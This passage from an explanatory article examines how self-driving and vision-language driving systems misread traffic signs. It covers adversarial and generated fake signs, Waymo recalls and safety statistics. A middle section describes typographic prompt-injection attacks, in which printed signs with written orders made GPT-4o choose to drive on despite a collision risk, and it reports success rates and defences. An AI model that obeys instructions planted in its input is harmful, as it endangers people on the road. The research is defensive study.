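The chance of fooling a model also varies with distance, and an attempt to hide a sign can fail if it works poorly over just one range of distances. Wang and colleagues printed RP2's altered stop sign and tested it on the research model it was designed for. The alteration hid the sign in 56.8% of cases on average, but in only 10.0% at distances of 5 to 10 metres. When they included memory in the calculation, its success rate fell to 6.6%. They also tested SIB on six models it was not designed for, and calculated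 that, with memory, it would hide a sign 12.4% of the time and fake one 64.2% of the time.

Memory can't fully explain the results on commercial cars. All 18 attempts to hide a stop sign from Car 1 failed, even though that car showed no evidence of memory. Car 2 had a memory and still missed the stop sign in two combinations. The cars' models presumably differ from the research models, and from each other, in ways that matter at least as much as memory.

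### Fake signs on production cars

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested the easier attack. They used an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or street art but that a sign reader detects as a particular sign. On two production cars from leading brands, the pictures made the display show a false 5 km/h limit or "children crossing" sign in 97% of runs.

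This result fits the calculation above, and the researchers cleared each car's memory between runs so that one success couldn't carry over to the next. It doesn't prove that memory explains the difference from the 6.67% in the earlier study, because the two teams used different attacks and possibly different cars. The 97% measures what the car displayed, not how it drove. The only evidence on driving behaviour comes from a simulation, in which a false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs.

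The pictures work because people and models don't rely on exactly the same features. Ma and colleagues generated imitation stop signs that each lacked one or more of the usual features. Without the word "STOP", only 19% looked like stop signs to people, but the models still detected 82%. Removing the octagonal shape reduced the models' detection rate to 62%. The models detected 54% of pictures that lacked the usual shape, colour, text and pattern, so they must also respond to features that people don't associate with stop signs.

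The pictures were less successful at looking ordinary. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought they showed a real stop sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one, and 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life.

### Billboards, T-shirts and the moon

Cars have also stopped for images that nobody designed to fool them. Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder* describes a Tesla Model 3 that kept braking in the middle of a road in April 2021. A billboard beside the road reminded drivers to stop for school buses and showed a police officer and a stop sign. Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (2021) includes reports from owners whose cars mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign and a low yellow moon for a traffic light. Tesla fixed the Burger King error in a software update. Schrader's *Tesla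 Autopilot Confuses Red Text on a Flag for Stop Light* (2020) describes a similar error that year, caused by the round red letters on a shop's flag.

In a better-controlled case from 2024, Jason Carr of Arizona filmed Waymo's driverless cars stopping for a T-shirt with a stop sign on it. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents lists the event as *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024). Some viewers objected that the cars might have stopped for a pedestrian about to step into the road. Carscoops reports that Carr then repeated the test from the pavement and a car stopped again. According to CarExpert's *How a t-shirt stopped this autonomous car in its tracks*, the car drove on when Carr hid the shirt or walked away. The effect of hiding the shirt suggests that the car was responding to the picture and not just the person. All of these cases come from individual videos,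 so they don't show how often such errors occur.

Unlike an adversarial pattern, the billboard and the T-shirt show a recognizable stop sign. The model labels the picture correctly, but the pictured sign doesn't apply to traffic. A car needs other evidence to tell the difference, such as the object's size, its mounting and whether the map shows a junction. Jalopnik points out that training a car to ignore signs on billboards could also make it ignore a real stop sign standing in front of one.

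### Written signs that give a model orders

Plain text in an image can also mislead a vision-language model. This is usually called a *typographic attack*. In 2021, according to *QuISE* (2026), researchers showed that a written label could override what a picture showed when CLIP classified it. The model treats the words as evidence about the scene. In a driving system that plans in words, the words can also act as a command.

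Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CHAI* on DriveLM, a research system that asks a vision-language model a series of questions about a street scene and ends with a driving decision. They added signs with short written instructions to photographs of real streets. With GPT-4o as the model, the signs changed up to 81.8% of decisions to the one the attacker wanted. Without the signs, GPT-4o chose that decision 6.2% of the time.

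They also tested a small robotic car in a university corridor. A second vehicle blocked its way, so the right decision was to stop, but a printed sign carried the instruction to go on. The table shows how often each model made the choice the attacker wanted. The researchers had not used the street scenes in the first row when designing the signs.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
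|---|---|---|---|---|
| New street photographs | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robotic car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL often made the dangerous choice without any sign, so the attack accounts for only about 18 percentage points of its 51.3% on street photographs. Burbano and colleagues think that the signs worked better on GPT-4o because it reads text better.

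In one run with the robotic car, GPT-4o wrote in its reasoning that moving forward could cause a collision, then took the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed. In another test, it followed a planted sign even though a real stop sign was in view. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so bystanders might not understand the instructions on a sign.

Wording mattered most, but the same word could fail in one design and work in another. Alvaro Cardenas, one of the project's leaders, says in UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) that the team doesn't fully understand why.

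### Blocking bad text without losing good text

These attacks exploit the same ability that lets a model handle an unfamiliar sign. A vision-language model, unlike a closed-set classifier, can read a handwritten "road closed, turn right" and act on it because, as in in-context learning, new text in the input changes the answer. But the message reaches the model as pixels, with nothing to show whether a road worker or a prankster wrote it.

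Chang and colleagues measured this trade-off with a GPT-4o system that edits pictures. Some pictures contained misleading text, such as an unrelated editing request, and others contained a legitimate notice, such as a copyright notice forbidding changes.

| Defence | Followed misleading text | Followed legitimate text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 55.9% |
| Remove every instruction found in the picture | 0% | 0% |
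| Judge each text before acting | 1.1% | 99.0% |

Removing all text from the picture stopped the attacks, but it also stopped the system from reading useful notices. A better defence uses three model calls. The first lists any text or symbols in the picture, the second decides whether they are helpful or misleading in that situation, and the third makes the plan. A low attack success rate alone can be a poor measure of safety, because a model may ignore legitimate text too. In one comparison, GPT-5 without a defence followed none of the misleading text but only 3.7% of the legitimate text. With the three-call defence, it followed 97.0% of the legitimate text.

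Chang and colleagues also tried the defence on a few edited street scenes. Without it, the model followed an advertisement's instruction to turn right and drove on towards a "Road Closed" sign, whereas with it, the model ignored the advertisement and stopped for the sign. These few examples don't establish a success rate. The defence's three calls also take time, which the researchers acknowledge could be a problem in driving. A judge that relies on the scene would also be unlikely to reject a fake "Road Closed" sign on an empty road, where nothing in the picture contradicts it.

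Another idea is to verify who put up a sign. Jalopnik suggests adding a machine-readable code to official signs. Burbano and colleagues object that authentication works only if everyone entitled to give instructions is known in advance, which is not true on a public street. A car that obeyed only coded signs would ignore someone holding up a handwritten warning after a crash.

### What this means for cars on the road

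Burbano and colleagues tested research systems, not commercial robotaxis, and most later work has done the same. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists attacks on AI-driven robots, and those from 2026 took place in simulation or on experimental robots.

For *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, Ismail (2026) asked the industry about CHAI. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems, replied that such an attack would matter only if a car relied entirely on one vision-language model for sensing and control. Its own design combines several models with separate safety checks and uses maps built from other vehicles' drives, so a new sign that other drivers have ignored would influence the car less. An unnamed source at a self-driving company said that no production car was yet controlled by a vision-language model alone. These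 are plausible reasons to expect a lower success rate, but neither Mobileye nor the source gave test results.

The results also depend on how a system turns words into movement. In DriveLM and the robotic car, the model's written answer is the driving decision, so changing the answer changes what the car does. Alpamayo 1.5's path depends far more on the camera images than on the written reasoning. A planted instruction might therefore have less effect, but the sign would also appear in those images and could still influence the path that way.

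## What do self-driving cars do when they meet something unfamiliar?

A self-driving car can often respond safely to something its models can't identify. It has a map, several kinds of sensor and limits on where it may drive, and it can stop or get advice from a human. These features mainly keep the car from hitting things. They help less when it has to obey a rule, such as waiting for a school bus or staying out of a closed lane. Most of Waymo's recalls in 2025 and 2026 followed failures to obey such rules.

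### Layers around the sign reader

A detailed map stores the positions of lanes, junctions and permanent signs. If a van hides a stop sign from the camera, the planning software can still use the map to stop the car at the line. But the map contains only what somebody has recorded, so it won't show a sign that workers put up an hour ago.

The sensors have different weaknesses. Cameras struggle in the dark, but lidar doesn't because it emits its own light. Fog weakens both. Radar works through fog but gives much less detail. Lidar measures how far away an object is without identifying it. If the echo of a laser pulse returns after a time *t*, the distance is *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. An echo from 50 metres away takes about a third of a microsecond.

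One common way to use such measurements is an occupancy grid, which divides the space around the car into cells and estimates how likely each one is to contain something solid. Each new reading *r* changes the odds:

$$\text{odds after } n \text{ readings}=\text{starting odds}\times\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(r_i\mid\text{occupied})}{P(r_i\mid\text{empty})}$$

If a cell on the car's map starts with even odds of being occupied, three readings that are each four times as likely for an occupied cell as for an empty one raise the odds to 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. A planner that keeps out of occupied cells will avoid a sofa on the road even if no model has a category for sofas. The formula assumes that the readings err independently, but spray from a lorry can cause repeated false echoes.

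This layer can fail too. In May 2024, a driverless Waymo hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley, and the company recalled 672 vehicles because its software had given the pole too low a damage score. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), covers another 1,212 vehicles, recalled after collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo owns its cars, so a recall usually means it updates their software or restricts where they drive.

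Companies can restrict where and when self-driving cars drive, which is called narrowing their operational design domain. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car detected possibly impassable floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit but did not give the danger enough priority, so it slowed down and kept going. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, describes an interim remedy that uses weather controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. The restriction works even if a car can't judge how deep the water is, but it also rules out many trips on dry roads.

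When a car can't continue safely, it should stop somewhere safe. Its stopping distance at speed *v*, with a reaction time *t* and braking at a rate *a*, is

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car that reacts in half a second and brakes moderately, at 3 m/s², needs about 26 metres to stop from 25 mph and 155 metres from 65 mph. A car stopped in a freeway lane also endangers the traffic behind it, so false alarms from a novelty detector are more dangerous on freeways.

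The car can also contact a remote worker, who provides information or advice while the car's own software still does the driving. This works best once the car has stopped, because at 65 mph a car travels about 290 metres during a ten-second wait for an answer.

### Speed-limit reading in ordinary cars

In an ordinary car, the driver is the main safety layer. Since July 2024, every new car sold in the European Union has had to include intelligent speed assistance, which displays the speed limit and warns a driver who exceeds it. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2021/1958 requires the system to have the right limit for at least 90% of the distance in a test on real roads.

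This figure isn't comparable with the winning committee's 99.46% on the German benchmark, because the EU test counts distance instead of pictures. A single missed sign can leave the display wrong for many kilometres. On a 100-kilometre route where the speed limit changes every 10 kilometres, one missed sign would use up the entire 10% allowance.

A camera that reads every number correctly can still get the limit wrong. In Germany, a sign with a town's name starts a 50 km/h limit without showing a number, and a small plate can restrict a limit to lorries or wet roads. Many cars therefore combine the camera with a map, although the map may be out of date at roadworks. The 90% is also a pass mark for new models rather than a measurement of cars in everyday use, which could be more or less accurate. A robotaxi has no driver to notice a wrong limit on the display and ignore it.

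### The school-bus recall

In much of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and wait until the signals end. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front and along its other side, near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on October 17.

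Waymo explains the cause in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. As a result, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive the car on to clear the path. The software had detected the bus and had stopped the car or begun to stop it, so the fault lay in how it prioritised its actions. The failure also occurred in a situation that the developers knew well.

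Waymo installed a fix in all affected cars between November 5 and 17 and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on December 10. It knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more violations that November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district asked the company to stop driving near schools during pick-up and drop-off. In an email to Waymo, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, mentioned 19 documented incidents in Austin and asked whether the company would comply. Waymo declined to suspend service, saying the update had already made its cars better than human drivers in such situations.

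#### The incident of January 12, 2026

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent accident investigator, describes a later case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Just before 8 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

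The immediate fault was the human advice. The car's software had been cautious enough to stop and ask the right question. But the system also allowed one wrong answer to override whatever had made the car stop. Suppose the car's models put the chance of active signals at 90%, and remote workers answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the odds after a "no" are

$$\frac{0.90}{0.10}\times\frac{0.05}{0.95}\approx 0.47$$

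The signals would still have a 32% chance of being active. A car that weighed the answer this way would wait or ask a second person, since waiting takes a few seconds and passing an active bus could kill a child. These percentages are only an example. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

Five other vehicles also passed the bus, including one in the lane next to the waiting Waymo shortly before the worker answered. Human drivers are therefore a low standard for this rule, though their violations don't excuse the robotaxi's.

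#### The 2026 review of the fix

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether the company's fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix.

The fix may still have had an effect. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before Waymo replaced it, and the later incidents may have been spread over a longer period. According to the blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the regulator keeps the total confidential, so outsiders can't compare the rates. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. But in the January case, a wrong answer from a human led to the same violation,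 so correcting the car's priorities was not enough.

### Freeway construction zones

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo states in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars did not recognise the signs. This is the clearest sign-recognition failure among these recalls. A better map could also have prevented it, because the road authority knew about the closures beforehand.

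On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In its filing with NHTSA, Waymo attributes this to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone", without specifying which fault occurred in which car.

The two faults can produce the same behaviour. Suppose the planner assigns a penalty of 40 to staying behind a hazard in the car's current lane, and compares this with the expected penalty for entering another lane. The expected penalty is the probability that the other lane is closed multiplied by the penalty for driving in a closed lane.

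| Version of the software | Probability that the lane is closed | Cost if it is | Expected cost of entering | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 100 | 30 | Enter |
| Better recognition | 60% | 100 | 60 | Stay out |
| Changed priorities | 30% | 200 | 60 | Stay out |

Someone who sees only the car's path can't tell which number was wrong. If the system computes these numbers separately, engineers can look them up in the car's records, but an end-to-end model may not produce them.

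The errors also came in clusters. Twelve of the 13 cars entered construction zones on two dates, five in Phoenix on April 19 and seven in the Bay Area on May 18. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure. Human drivers vary more, so they are less likely to repeat one another's mistakes.

Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. The recall update was meant to improve recognition of construction zones, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. The company also improved its information about planned closures and made more remote assistance available. It began resuming freeway driving on June 25.

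### Closed lanes and police officers in November 2026

The problem returned that autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. On November 10, a Waymo tried to overtake police who were holding back freeway traffic and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

The police were carrying out a "traffic break", in which patrol cars weave slowly across all lanes so that nobody can pass. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he stayed behind the police because a driver can guess what they want. No sign announces the temporary rule. The fault probably lay in understanding that rule, because a car could detect every vehicle correctly and still not work out that it mustn't pass.

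California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a department spokesperson cites an "imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars repeatedly entered active construction zones. He says the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May 18 incidents. Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere else too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas where it had used them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

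On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, which appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns incidents involving closed freeway lanes, in which Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a remedy and keeping its cars off freeways.

The other recall concerns junctions where a person directs traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a car followed an officer's directions, something then hid the officer from view, and there was a collision. Waymo finished updating the software on November 6. The car had evidently recognised the officer but had difficulty determining how long the instruction lasted. Cars need to remember hand signals, as some already do road signs, but it is harder to judge when a hand signal stops applying, because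 the officer may change it or leave.

The known faults differ from case to case:

| Case | What the car did | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Stopped or slowed, then moved off to avoid blocking a priority vehicle | Priorities |
| School bus, January 12, 2026 | Stopped, asked and received a wrong answer | Human advice |
| Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | Drove past closure signs | Recognition |
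| Flooded road, April 2026 | Detected the water but only slowed | Priorities |
| Bay Area lanes, May 2026 | Drove between cones | Priorities, recognition or both |
| Police traffic break, November 2026 | Tried to overtake | Probably rules |
| Officer at a junction, 2026 | Lost sight of the officer | Probably rules |

A perfect sign reader would have prevented the Phoenix incidents and perhaps some of those in the Bay Area, but it would have made little difference to the others.

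### Waymo's crash record and its critics

Waymo argues that its cars are much safer than human drivers overall. Rivers quotes the company's claim of 95% fewer serious crashes. When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, a reduction of about 92%.

If these figures are roughly right, the layers that prevent collisions work very well in the places where Waymo drives. But the figures are Waymo's own comparisons and depend on the choice of human benchmark. People drive in storms, on unfamiliar rural roads and while drunk, whereas Waymo chooses its cities and can withdraw its cars from bad weather. A fair comparison has to use the same kinds of road and allow for those choices.

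The figures are weaker evidence about deaths, which are rare per mile. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles. At that rate, we would expect two or three deaths over 200 million miles, about the distance Waymo had announced by 2026. A fleet no safer than average would have roughly a 10% chance of covering that distance without a death.

Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that happens not to cause a crash. None of the 12 school-bus citations in the 2025 recall involved a collision. If *q* is the chance of a collision each time a car illegally passes a bus, the chance of 12 passes without one is (1 − *q*)¹², which stays above 5% for any *q* up to about 22%. The true risk is surely far lower, but 12 passes are too few to show how low it is.

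In the recall report, Waymo points out that its sensors could still detect people and avoid collisions while a car was passing a bus. That reduces the danger, but the car should still wait, because a child may step out from behind the bus too late for any car to stop. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school. According to NHTSA, Waymo reported minor injuries. No school bus was involved, and the investigation does not establish that the car was at fault.

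Regulators and critics have mostly focused on such specific dangers. California acted on construction zones without waiting for a collision, because workers there stand close to traffic. Hogan accepts that Waymo's cars are good at avoiding obstacles, but argues that driving is also a social activity that involves gestures and improvised arrangements no rulebook covers. A fleet can have far fewer crashes than human drivers on ordinary roads and still be too dangerous for freeways with construction work.

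### How ISO 21448 treats unknown hazards

In the cases above, the car behaved dangerously even though nothing seems to have broken and the software ran as its developers had built it. Much of vehicle safety engineering deals with parts that break, but ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards like these. Engineers often call it SOTIF, short for "safety of the intended functionality". It doesn't cover cybersecurity attacks, which have their own standard.

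The standard sorts driving situations by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to dangerous behaviour:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Confirm by testing | Improve the system or restrict its use |
| Unknown | No action needed unless it turns out to be hazardous | Search for it, before and after release |

Developers try to reduce both the known and the unknown hazards in the "hazardous" column. For a known hazard, they look for its triggering conditions, such as a ramp closed only by a sign. They can then improve the sign reader, add planned closures to the map or keep the car off freeways. They can't list unknown hazards, so they search for them through analysis, simulation and driving. They also have to set a limit for the remaining risk and give evidence that the system meets it. The standard does not set a single limit for all vehicles.

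Such evidence takes a lot of driving. If dangerous failures occur at random at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *m* miles without one is

$$P(\text{no failure})=e^{-rm}$$

A fleet has to drive about 30 million miles without a failure to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below one in 10 million miles. According to NHTSA, Waymo was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, so this would have taken about 15 weeks. The software release with the school-bus error was in wide use for only about nine weeks.

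A new release also weakens the evidence from earlier miles, because the calculation assumes that the software stays the same. Developers can replay old recordings and run millions of simulated miles on the new version, but a simulation contains only situations that somebody has thought of or recorded. The calculation also assumes that the roads stay the same, so thirty million miles on city streets would provide little evidence about how a car handles freeway closures.

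### How a failure becomes training data

After a car fails in an unexpected situation, Waymo can use the event in its "outer learning loop". If the car failed at a closed lane, for example, engineers could save the recording, label the cones and the closed area, and simulate the scene with different lighting, cone spacing and traffic.

A few recordings have little influence on training. If 13 of a million training clips show closed lanes, they make up 0.0013% of the data, and a model could fail to learn from them with almost no effect on its average loss. If developers count each of them 1,000 times, their share rises to about 1.3%. The model might then memorise those 13 places instead of learning what a closure looks like, as the driving models tested on familiar streets appear to have done. Testing it on closures in other places would show whether this had happened.

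Retraining is only one possible repair, and Waymo's interim remedy for flooding is an example of another. If a remote worker gives a wrong answer, the fix may be a clearer question, better video or a second opinion.

Even a fast repair leaves the fleet exposed for weeks. The first school-bus event that Waymo later linked to the defect happened on September 22, 2025, and the last affected car received the fix 56 days later. For construction zones, every driverless car had the new software 79 days after the first incident in Phoenix. The 11 closed-lane incidents that autumn happened after that update, so the update had not prepared the cars for every kind of closure.

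An update can also introduce new errors, as the August 2025 release did with school buses. Developers therefore have to test each release both on situations that earlier versions handled well and on those where they failed.
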